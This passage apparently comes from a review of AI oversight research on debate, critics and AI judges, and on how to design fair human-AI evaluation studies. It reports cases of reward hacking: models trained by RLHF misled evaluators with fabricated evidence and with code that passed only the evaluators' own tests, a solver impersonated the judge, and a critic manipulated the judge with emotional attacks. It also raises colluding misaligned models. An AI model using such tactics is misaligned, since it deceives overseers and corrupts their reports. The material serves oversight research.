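
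Real judges who would have been more accurate if they had always trusted the model could have provided a useful signal too. In the first experiment by Recchia and colleagues, people who chatted with the model ended up agreeing with about 82% of its right answers and only 62.5% of its wrong ones, a gap of about 20 points.

The judge doesn't have to be present when people use the model. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, by Brown-Cohen and Kenton, describes experiments at Google DeepMind that use a critic and a judge only during training. Afterwards, the developers keep only the model's first answer. Users would still defer to the model, but oversight would have improved it. Roger's case for open consultancy was based on the same idea.

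Deference has another weakness: it relies on the model's record. Suppose a model is right on 95% of ordinary questions but always lies about its own safety, and 20 of its next 1,000 questions are about its safety. A judge who accepted every answer would still be right about 93% of the time but would miss all 20 lies. Testing the model on ordinary questions would not reveal the problem.

Some checks work even against a model that is trying to mislead. In an example from *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, an organizer looks for conflicts in a conference schedule by picking requirements at random and checking them against fixed records. If one requirement in ten is broken, 22 random checks have about a 90% chance of finding a problem, whatever the model says to defend the schedule. The paper proves that a reviewer can use such checks to limit the chance of ever accepting a false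 claim, but only if the task allows checks with a known chance of exposing an error and the reviewer's own mistakes are rare enough. Its simulations used AI models as reviewers, so they don't show how reliably people would carry out the checks.

### Why a good judge can become a bad one

The average gap between how often a judge accepts right and wrong answers can hide the few wrong answers that matter most. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of right answers, 50% of ordinary wrong ones, and 95% of wrong ones that include invented statistics. If only one wrong answer in ten includes invented statistics, the judge accepts 54.5% of wrong answers overall. With a model that is right 75% of the time, this judge would reach about 79% accuracy, compared with 75% from deferring to the model.

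But an answer with invented statistics gets a reward of 0.95 on average and a right answer gets 0.90, so training makes invented statistics more common. Once every wrong answer has them, the judge rewards wrong answers more than right ones. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means the model learns to exploit mistakes in the reward instead of getting better at the task. Whether a protocol is safe to train on therefore depends on the answers a model will learn to give, which may be very different from the ones it gives now.

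Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) showed in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that this can happen with human evaluators even when nobody intends it. They gave small models, with about 7 billion parameters, two tasks. In one, the model answered a two-choice question about a long passage from QuALITY and argued for its answer. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a difficult problem.

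Asking people to rate every answer during training would have been too expensive, so the researchers used automatic substitutes. For the reading task, they trained one reward model on people's judgments of similar arguments and another on general preferences between chatbot replies. For programming, they had noticed that people usually wrote a few simple tests, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests available.

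People then evaluated answers from before and after training, without knowing which were which. For reading, 35 experienced readers had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. For programming, 10 students with Python experience had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests. The results were as follows:

| | Reading, reward from judgments of arguments | Reading, reward from general preferences | Programming |
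|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in how often people approved the answer | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate, before and after | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers that people accepted, before and after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' actual accuracy barely improved. In the first reading experiment, the evaluators' correction rate fell from 59% to 35%, and they made more mistakes than they would have by guessing at random.

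Harder questions cannot explain the rise in accepted errors, because that comparison covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training. People did not try less hard either, since they used the full three minutes on the reading questions and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds, compared with 540 before training).

The trained models had become better at defending wrong answers. On the reading task, their arguments were more consistent and their fabricated evidence was more believable. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote. In one example, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the full set of tests, compared with 58.3% for the earlier model's program, but the evaluator accepted the worse program because it passed all the tests they had written.

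When Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for being correct instead, accuracy improved and the models' wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem, not reinforcement learning itself. Today's models and training methods are very different, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest. The participants also worked without a critic or any other protocol. But the study shows that people can put in more effort and still become worse judges, because the model has adapted to how they judge.

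### Measuring how much honesty pays

Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, argue that judge accuracy is the wrong way to measure oversight protocols. By that measure, simply trusting the model, which they call OpenTrust, would beat protocols with weak judges because current models are mostly truthful, even though it provides no oversight.

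Their alternative, the agent score difference, compares two situations. In one, the model argues for the true answer, and the judge ends up giving that answer a probability of *p*<sub>true</sub>. In the other, the model argues for the false answer, and the judge gives the false answer a probability of *p*<sub>false</sub>. The score is

log *p*<sub>true</sub> − log *p*<sub>false</sub>.

The score is positive if the model does better by telling the truth and negative if it does better by lying. The two probabilities need not add up to 1, because they come from different conversations. If the judge believes a truthful model with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6, the score is about 0.29.

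Two protocols can have the same judge accuracy and very different scores. Suppose an adviser currently tells the truth 90% of the time, and measure accuracy as the average probability the judge gives to the right answer:

| | Plain deference | Careful checking |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in the adviser when it tells the truth | 100% | 90% |
| Belief in the adviser when it lies | 100% | 10% |
| Judge's accuracy | 90% | 90% |
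| Agent score difference | 0 | 2.2 |

A judge who checks carefully loses some accuracy by doubting true answers and gains the same amount by doubting false ones, so a test of accuracy would show no benefit from checking. But careful checking gives a model rewarded for convincing the judge a strong incentive to be honest, and it has no such incentive if the judge simply defers to it.

For their experiment, Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues replaced the logarithms with a formula based on squared errors, which avoids infinite scores. As they write it, the formula simplifies to 2(*p*<sub>true</sub> − *p*<sub>false</sub>), which is twice the gap *c* − *s* if we treat the judge's probabilities as acceptance rates. The highest possible score is 2.

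They tested it on 100 grade-school mathematics problems with two possible answers each. The judge was GPT-4o-mini, and three stronger models acted as debaters and consultants, some of them with a calculator. The average scores were as follows:

| Protocol | Agent score difference |
|---|---|
| Judge alone, with the model rewarded for matching its view | 1.24 |
| One argument, no questions | 1.23 |
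| Consultancy, where the judge can ask questions | 0.28 to 0.37 |
| Debate | 1.37 to 1.42 |

Debate rewarded honesty the most, but only slightly more than the judge did with no help. Consultancy was far worse, and the researchers suggest that conversation made the judge easier to manipulate. Their instructions may also have contributed, because they told only the consultants that it didn't matter whether their arguments were correct.

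This was a small demonstration with one AI judge, and the researchers did not train any models. They told models to argue for false answers, so the results depend on how well an obedient model imitates a dishonest one. The score is also an average, so it can hide a few lies that the judge nearly always believes, and a model trained to convince the judge would learn to tell those lies. The researchers suggest that future work also look at the worst cases.

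### Adding a critic to the reward

A critic that points out a judge's mistakes might keep a model from learning to exploit them. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* found that debate beat open consultancy in three combinations of models. In those three, the critic lowered the share of wrong answers accepted by the AI judge by 7 to 10 percentage points and hardly changed the share of right answers it rejected. The researchers did not train a model with these verdicts.

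The paper argues that accepting wrong answers is a more serious mistake in training than rejecting right ones, because it teaches a model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while rejecting a right answer only withholds a reward. The formula *c* − *s* counts the two mistakes equally. But random rejections of right answers mostly slow learning, while a judge who reliably accepts one kind of wrong answer teaches the model to produce it.

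How much debate helped depended on the judge's instructions. For one combination, debate raised the judge's macro-F1 score by 14 points with the original instructions but by only about 7 with simpler ones, because the simpler instructions made the judge better at evaluating answers without a critic. In a later update, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) added a mathematics task and concluded in *When does debate help a weak judge?* that debate helps a weak judge only if the judge is above a certain level of ability.

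In 2026, the research group Arcadia Alignment had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 50 solutions to each problem and studied what happens when the judge's favorite of several is kept. This imitates training because it favors whatever the judge rewards. On ten programming problems, choosing solutions this way made the judge more likely to approve them but lowered their accuracy. When the judge also read a critique of each solution, choosing its favorite improved accuracy.

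Choosing the critiques that most damaged each solution made no measurable difference, so an ordinary critic seemed to be enough. But the main experiments covered only 28 problems, and the judges were AI models that gave a verdict without reasoning first. Choosing among existing answers also cannot reveal tricks that a model would learn only through long training.

### Critics who exploit the judge

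In an earlier paper, *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained models to win debates about QuALITY stories and found that judges became more accurate. The debaters had to defend assigned answers, so the experiment could not show whether training would lead a model to choose better answers itself.

In 2026, Wells and colleagues trained models that chose their own answers to competition mathematics problems. One copy of a Qwen model proposed a solution, another criticized it, and a weaker AI judge decided whether the solution was right. Training with the critic led to more accurate solutions than training on the judge's verdicts alone, but less accurate solutions than training on the correct answers.

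But the critic also learned to exploit the judge. It attacked correct and incorrect solutions alike in harsh, emotional language, and the judge rejected more and more of the correct ones. In the longer version of the debate, the critic sometimes agreed with the solution at first, then condemned it in its final turn, when the other model could no longer reply.

The formula allows solutions to keep improving while the judge gets worse, as they did here. Suppose a judge accepts only 20% of right solutions and 5% of wrong ones. If 90% of the solutions are right, the judge's verdicts are correct just 27.5% of the time, too rarely for anyone to rely on them. Yet a right solution still earns four times as much reward, on average, as a wrong one. The results came from a single training run per setup, so they are more useful as an illustration of what can go wrong than as an estimate of how much debate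 helps.

### A longer test at Google DeepMind

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used harder problems and a stronger model in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the paper behind Brown-Cohen and Kenton's post. They trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash to act as both solver and critic. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which did not change during training. It voted eight times on each solution. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favor, and the critic received the rest. If six votes went to the solver, for example, the solver received 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

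They compared this with the same judge and no critic, and with rewards based on the correct answers. The highest accuracies on problems not used in training were as follows:

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| AI judge, no critic | 72.6% |
| AI judge and critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

The critic added only about two points, or 45% of the gap between using the judge alone and using the correct answers. The larger benefit came later in training, when the critic kept the solver's accuracy near its peak. Without a critic, accuracy fell while the solver's reward kept rising. On tasks with no known answers, developers could not tell when accuracy had peaked, so they could easily train for too long.

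Debate training also made deferring to the solver more accurate, even though the judge was weaker than the trained solver. The judge model scored 66.7% when it solved the problems itself, and the solver started slightly below that. By the end of training, someone who accepted all of the solver's answers would have been correct about eight percentage points more often than before.

Without a critic, the solver learned to win by writing comments that pretended to come from the judge, such as a statement that the judge was convinced. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions included some kind of impersonation, and by 60%, almost all did. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. With a critic, the solver did not learn to impersonate the judge, though it still took shortcuts and occasionally declared that a problem was flawed.

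In early experiments without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that accuracy collapsed. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this, but they could also stop a critic from explaining a subtle error. A critic told to be honest and confirm correct solutions still ended up making the same petty objections as one told to argue against the solution, because the reward for winning outweighed the instruction.

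Kenton and colleagues also trained a critic using the correct answers. It learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones, but was slow to learn how to convince the judge of the truth. A weak judge can therefore fail to benefit from much of a good critic's knowledge.

Two results suggest how debate might work in harder conditions. When the researchers weakened the judge by not letting it reason before giving a verdict, the solver exploited it sooner, but letting the solver reply to the critic made up for much of the weakness. When they told the solver to give wrong answers, it did so at first, then learned to ignore the instruction, with or without a critic, because right answers were rewarded more. An instruction is much easier to override than a learned goal, though, and Brown-Cohen and Kenton warn that two already misaligned models could cooperate to fool the judge.

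The evidence that debate prevents reward hacking is encouraging but incomplete. The researchers used a learning rate four times lower in the debate runs for stability, and only half of each batch trained the solver. Debate may therefore have only delayed some of the reward hacking it appeared to prevent, although both players seemed to have stopped changing much by the middle of training. The researchers also did only three runs without a critic and four with one.

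The two 2026 projects also got different results on whether improving the critic helps. Arcadia Alignment found no clear benefit, while Kenton and colleagues report that early versions with a fixed critic did no better than versions with no critic. Long training may explain the difference, since it gives a solver time to learn what a fixed critic misses, but neither project tested this directly.

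All the judges in the 2026 training experiments were AI models, and the problems had definite answers. An AI judge that is swayed by bold text, or by a model claiming to speak for the judge, may have different weaknesses from a person. Wen and colleagues' models did mislead people, but those people had no critic to help them. Carro and colleagues found that people can benefit from reading a debate, but their debaters had not been trained to win over human readers.

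## What must a fair test compare?

Most experiments on oversight protocols leave out at least one comparison that could change their conclusion. *Keeping an Eye on AI* lists three increasingly demanding standards for effective oversight. A person can take over when the AI fails, detect and override its errors, or work with it well enough that the two together outperform either alone. Because judges also change correct answers to wrong ones, a test that measures only error detection cannot show whether checking the AI beats trusting it.

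### Six arms

A design that could settle it has six arms, or conditions, that all answer the same questions:

| Arm | Mistaken conclusion it rules out |
|---|---|
| Judge alone, with the same time and tools | The protocol helped, when judges would have found the same answers without it |
| Model alone | Judges improved on the model, when they only gained by copying it |
| Model alone, with as much computing as the protocol uses | Debate or critique helped, when extra attempts by the model would have helped as much |
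| Open consultancy | The protocol's extra steps helped, when reading the model's answer and reasons was enough |
| The protocol itself | The combined score must lie between the judge's and the model's |
| A fixed know-or-defer rule | Judges evaluated the model's claims, when they only kept the answers they knew and accepted the rest |

Singh (2025) simulated people and AIs choosing routes along roads that might hide bombs. The results of the combined systems did not simply fall between those of people alone and AI alone, so the conclusion in the fifth row is wrong.

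It is hard to keep a judge from getting AI help now that search engines show AI-written text. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological safety tests, warns that people in a control group may get help this way or use a chatbot after hours. Screen recordings, which Recchia and colleagues collected in their main experiment, at least let researchers look for violations.

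The model that answers alone should be the same system that helps the judges. In the study by Shi and colleagues, the models could search the web when they answered questions from two of the datasets alone, but not when they assisted people. On those datasets, people may have done worse than the model partly because they were helped by a weaker version of it.

To match computing budgets, researchers have to count the computation used by every debater, critic and AI judge. If a debate takes six responses, for example, the model alone could answer six times and give its most common answer. Counting tokens would be more exact than counting responses, since later turns in a debate also require reading the earlier ones.

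For open consultancy, Recchia and colleagues suggest considering Roger's version with a trained consultant. They acknowledge that it would be harder to beat than the version they used, in which the consultant was untrained.

The know-or-defer rule keeps a judge's answer when the judge's confidence is above a fixed level and accepts the model's answer otherwise. Testing it needs no extra participants. Judges give an answer and a confidence level before they see anything from the model, and researchers then calculate what each judge would have scored under the rule. The main experiment by Recchia and colleagues collected judges' initial probabilities, so its data would allow this calculation.

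Even when a test compares the right groups, small differences in how researchers run each group can produce false results. Shi and colleagues found two such problems in their own data. On one dataset, leftover responses from earlier work gave the unassisted group about seven answers per question, while the assisted groups had about three. A vote of seven people is usually more accurate than a vote of three, so assistance looked harmful when it wasn't. On another dataset, their software discarded 26% of unassisted answers because of formatting, but almost none from people who worked through subtasks. That accounted for most of the apparent benefit of the subtasks.

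### Which questions to use

A random sample of the questions a model faces in ordinary use shows how much a protocol would help in practice, but it contains few errors. A model that is 90% accurate makes about 100 errors on 1,000 questions. If judges correct half of them, the standard error of the correction rate (its typical sampling error) is 5 percentage points.

Researchers can collect more errors by running the model on a larger pool and keeping more of the questions it gets wrong. With 500 wrong answers and 500 right ones, the standard error of the correction rate falls to 2.2 points. They then have to reweight the results by the model's real accuracy.

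This enriched set doesn't give a better estimate of the overall gain, though. If judges spoil 3.3% of right answers, the standard error of the gain is 0.73 points with the natural mix and 0.76 with the enriched one, after weighting both by the model's known accuracy. The enriched set has fewer right answers, so it measures the spoiling rate less precisely, and that rate applies to most questions in ordinary use.

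Judges may also become warier when half of the answers they see are wrong, which would change both rates. The natural mix is therefore safer for the main result, with an enriched set as a supplement for studying corrections.

Choosing hard questions, like enrichment, makes the model easier to beat than it would be on ordinary work. Shi and colleagues screened more than 40 sets of questions for ones on which a test model scored below 70%. They most often rejected a set because models already did too well on it. This selection makes sense in a search for complementarity, which needs errors to correct.

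### What to measure

Researchers should report accuracy separately for the questions the model got right and the ones it got wrong, because an overall score can hide a loss of oversight. When Shi and colleagues had people work through subtasks with Gemini's help, the accuracy of their majority votes rose from 62.5% to 64.5%. But on the questions Gemini got wrong by itself, their accuracy fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. On one dataset, the model had already filled in 96% of the subtasks, so people mostly reviewed its answers. The earlier doubt about random assignment in this study applies here too.

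A fair test also needs to report people's confidence separately for the model's correct and wrong answers. A protocol that left accuracy unchanged but made people more confident in the model's wrong answers would look harmless in a report that gave only accuracy.

A fair test must compare time and cost, because accepting the model's answer takes almost none of either. Shi and colleagues found that large increases in the time people took did not consistently make them more accurate. At the $17.50 per question that Recchia and colleagues paid, a protocol that added two right answers per 100 questions would cost $875 per added answer, before any computing costs. Some of that money could instead pay for more attempts by the model.

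Researchers also have to choose every adjustable part of the protocol on data separate from the test data, so that luck doesn't inflate the gain. These parts include the routing threshold, the cut-off for the know-or-defer rule, the prompts and the number of debate rounds. Shi and colleagues kept two of their eight datasets entirely for testing. In the other six, they put all questions based on the same material in either the tuning set or the test set, so that a test question would not closely resemble one used for tuning.

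### Should judges know the model's answer?

Recchia and colleagues recommend that some studies show judges the model's usual answer before the protocol begins, to imitate the bias they may bring to real oversight. Showing the answer to a random half of the judges would show how much seeing it first changes their correction and spoiling rates.

The other half should guess the model's answer before they start. If most of them guess correctly, hiding the answer has achieved little. This check matters especially for debates with assigned sides, because assigning sides is meant to hide the model's preference.

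Recchia and colleagues also want tests of whether more time or computing helps judges who start with the wrong belief. More time might let them find the error, but it might also let them collect more support for that belief.

### How many judgments are enough?

Suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly. Judges following a protocol correct its answer on 5% of all questions and replace a right answer with a wrong one on 3%, so accuracy rises to 92%. The judges have corrected half of the model's errors and spoiled 3.3% of its right answers.

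A paired test compares the answers before and after checking on each question. It gives a question 1 point if checking corrected the answer, −1 if checking spoiled it, and 0 otherwise. The number of questions needed follows in four steps:

1. The average score is 0.05 − 0.03 = 0.02, the two-point gain.
2. If the protocol made no difference overall, the variance of the scores would be the share of questions on which correctness changed, 0.05 + 0.03 = 0.08. With *n* questions, the standard error of the average would be √(0.08/*n*).
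3. A test at the 5% level requires an average at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For the experiment to have 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of reaching that level, the true gain must be another 0.84 standard errors away, or 2.80 in total.
4. Setting 0.02 = 2.80 × √(0.08/*n*) gives *n* = 2.80² × 0.08/0.02², or about 1,570.

Pairing, where the model and the judges answer the same questions, saves a lot of work. If they answered two separate random sets, each set would need about 3,200 questions, because one set might happen to be easier than the other.

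*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends a significance level of 0.005 for new claims about AI's effects, because false positives in a young field set bad precedents. This stricter standard would raise the number of judgments needed in this example again, to about 2,660.

These figures assume that every judgment is independent, with a new question and a new judge each time, but real experiments reuse both. If ten people judge the same question and see the same misleading search result, most of them may make the same mistake. Their ten judgments then provide much less information than ten judgments on different questions.

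If *m* people judge each question, and the correlation between two people's scores on the same question is *ρ*, the required number of judgments grows by a factor of

1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*.

If ten people judge each question and their judgments on the same question have a correlation of 0.3, the experiment would need 3.7 times as many judgments as it would if they were independent. That is about 5,800 judgments on 580 questions. A similar correction applies when one person judges many questions, since a careless or unusually skilled judge affects all of them.

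The main experiment by Recchia and colleagues produced 5,088 judgments, but on only 48 questions, 12 of which the AI model got wrong. Their analysis accounted for differences among both people and questions, and the questions varied about three times as much. Recruiting more people would have added little evidence about how the protocol would perform on new questions.

*AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) makes the right comparison but has a similar limit. People who managed stock with help from a language model scored 0.534 on average, while the better of the two alternatives, people alone or the model alone, scored 0.484. The p-value of 0.0001 came from repeatedly resampling the participants. But everyone faced the same three scenarios, so the result is strong evidence that the advantage would hold for new participants and much weaker evidence that it would hold in new scenarios.

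*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues that seeking statistical power makes no sense in research on how AI changes what people can do, and that a rich description of their behavior is more useful. Description can explain why a protocol fails, as participants' own accounts did in the work on confirmation bias. But researchers can't use it to distinguish a two-point gain from a two-point loss, and many of the differences between checking the model and deferring to it are about that size.

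### What the main studies compared

The table covers studies in which judges chose or gave an answer. It leaves out the protocol itself, which every study included:

| Study | Judge alone | Model alone | Model with extra attempts | Open consultancy | Know-or-defer rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowman and colleagues | Yes | Yes | 20 attempts | The protocol was a form of it | No |
| Recchia and colleagues, first experiment | First answers only | Yes | No | Yes | No |
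| Recchia and colleagues, main experiment | Ten people, not randomized | Score known, difference not tested | No | Yes | No |
| Kenton and colleagues (2024), AI judges | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Everett and colleagues | First answers only | Yes | No | Yes, for doctors who saw the AI's analysis first | No |
| Jain and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Up to 50 attempts | Yes, for people who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict | No |
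| Carro and colleagues | First answers only | No | No | No | No |
| Xu and colleagues | Yes | Yes | 20 attempts | Similar: two possible answers | Similar rule |
| Shi and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | Similar: three possible answers | Similar rule |

The "similar rule" in the last two rows used the person's or the model's answer, whichever had the higher confidence after both confidence scores were adjusted to the same scale. No study had all six arms. The know-or-defer rule was left out most often, although it is the easiest to add.

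The 2026 guidelines for randomized trials offer a template that makes such gaps easier to see. A claim should include the people, their task, the condition they were in, what the researchers compared it with, the size and uncertainty of the change, and the study period. "Debate improves accuracy" is inadequate because it leaves out the comparison.

### Repeating the test with better models

A protocol that outperforms one model may not outperform its successor. Ho, Martin and Tagal (2026) argue in *The Law of Evaluation* that AI governance needs continuing evaluation instead of occasional tests. *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making* (Gonzalez, Donahue and colleagues, 2026) also includes continuous training and evaluation among its principles for designing human-AI teams.

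Each round should use one fixed version of the model and rerun every arm. Extra attempts may help a new model more or less than they helped the old one, so the old scores are no longer a fair comparison. An enriched set also needs new errors, because a better model will answer many of the old questions correctly.

Testing each improved model on the same questions shows whether a protocol is still worth using for that work. Testing each one on harder questions, chosen so that the model is again right about 75% of the time, shows whether judges can still recognize errors on harder problems.

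Recchia and colleagues explain why the second series matters. In a 2025 study of debate, Joshua Engels and colleagues found that more capable AI judges did better, and that more capable debaters did not make the judges do worse. But the questions did not get harder, so the better judges may simply have known more of the answers.

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues propose another way to look ahead, by testing whether honesty is rewarded more as models become more persuasive. In their small experiment, the reward for honesty grew under debate but showed no clear trend under consultancy. They caution that such a trend is not guaranteed to continue in much more capable models.

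The test also needs more judgments when the model is more accurate. If a model is 99% accurate and judges fix half of its errors but change 0.3% of all answers from right to wrong, the gain is 0.2 percentage points. Detecting it would take about 15,700 independent judgments, ten times as many as in the earlier example.

Mistakes in the answer key become more important too. Suppose a model and the answer key are each right on 95% of two-option questions, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree on 9.5% of questions, and the model will be right in half of those cases. A judge who changed all of these answers to match the key would score 100% but would be no more accurate than the model. Experts should therefore recheck the questions on which the model and the key disagree, along with a sample of those on which they agree.

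### When there is no agreed answer

Many tasks, such as writing a research plan, have no single right answer. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) notes that evaluators often score open-ended tasks with rubrics, or lists of criteria for a good response. Researchers should write the rubric before they see any answers, and graders should not know which arm an answer came from.

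A rubric can still reward the wrong qualities. The guidelines for randomized trials warn that AI can raise scores just by making answers longer or more fluent. If a protocol made every plan longer, a higher score might not mean the plans were better.

Comparing each judge's final version with the model's original tests deference more directly. Suppose a model writes a plan and a judge either approves it or changes it. Graders then see both versions in random order. A change counts as a correction if they prefer the new version and as a spoiled answer if they prefer the original. By the same sample-size calculation as before, about 390 independent comparisons are enough to detect the difference if judges improve 20% of the plans and make 12% worse.

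The graders need an advantage over the judges, such as more time, more expertise or access to a source the judges could not see. Otherwise, they may prefer a persuasive but flawed plan for the same reasons the judges did. Researchers can sometimes provide that advantage by waiting to see whether a forecast comes true, or by carrying out both versions of a plan and comparing the results.

They can also mix in tasks with known flaws to check whether graders notice problems at all. But success on those tasks may not carry over to the rest. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues acknowledge that a protocol may do well in tests only because those tests use questions with known answers.
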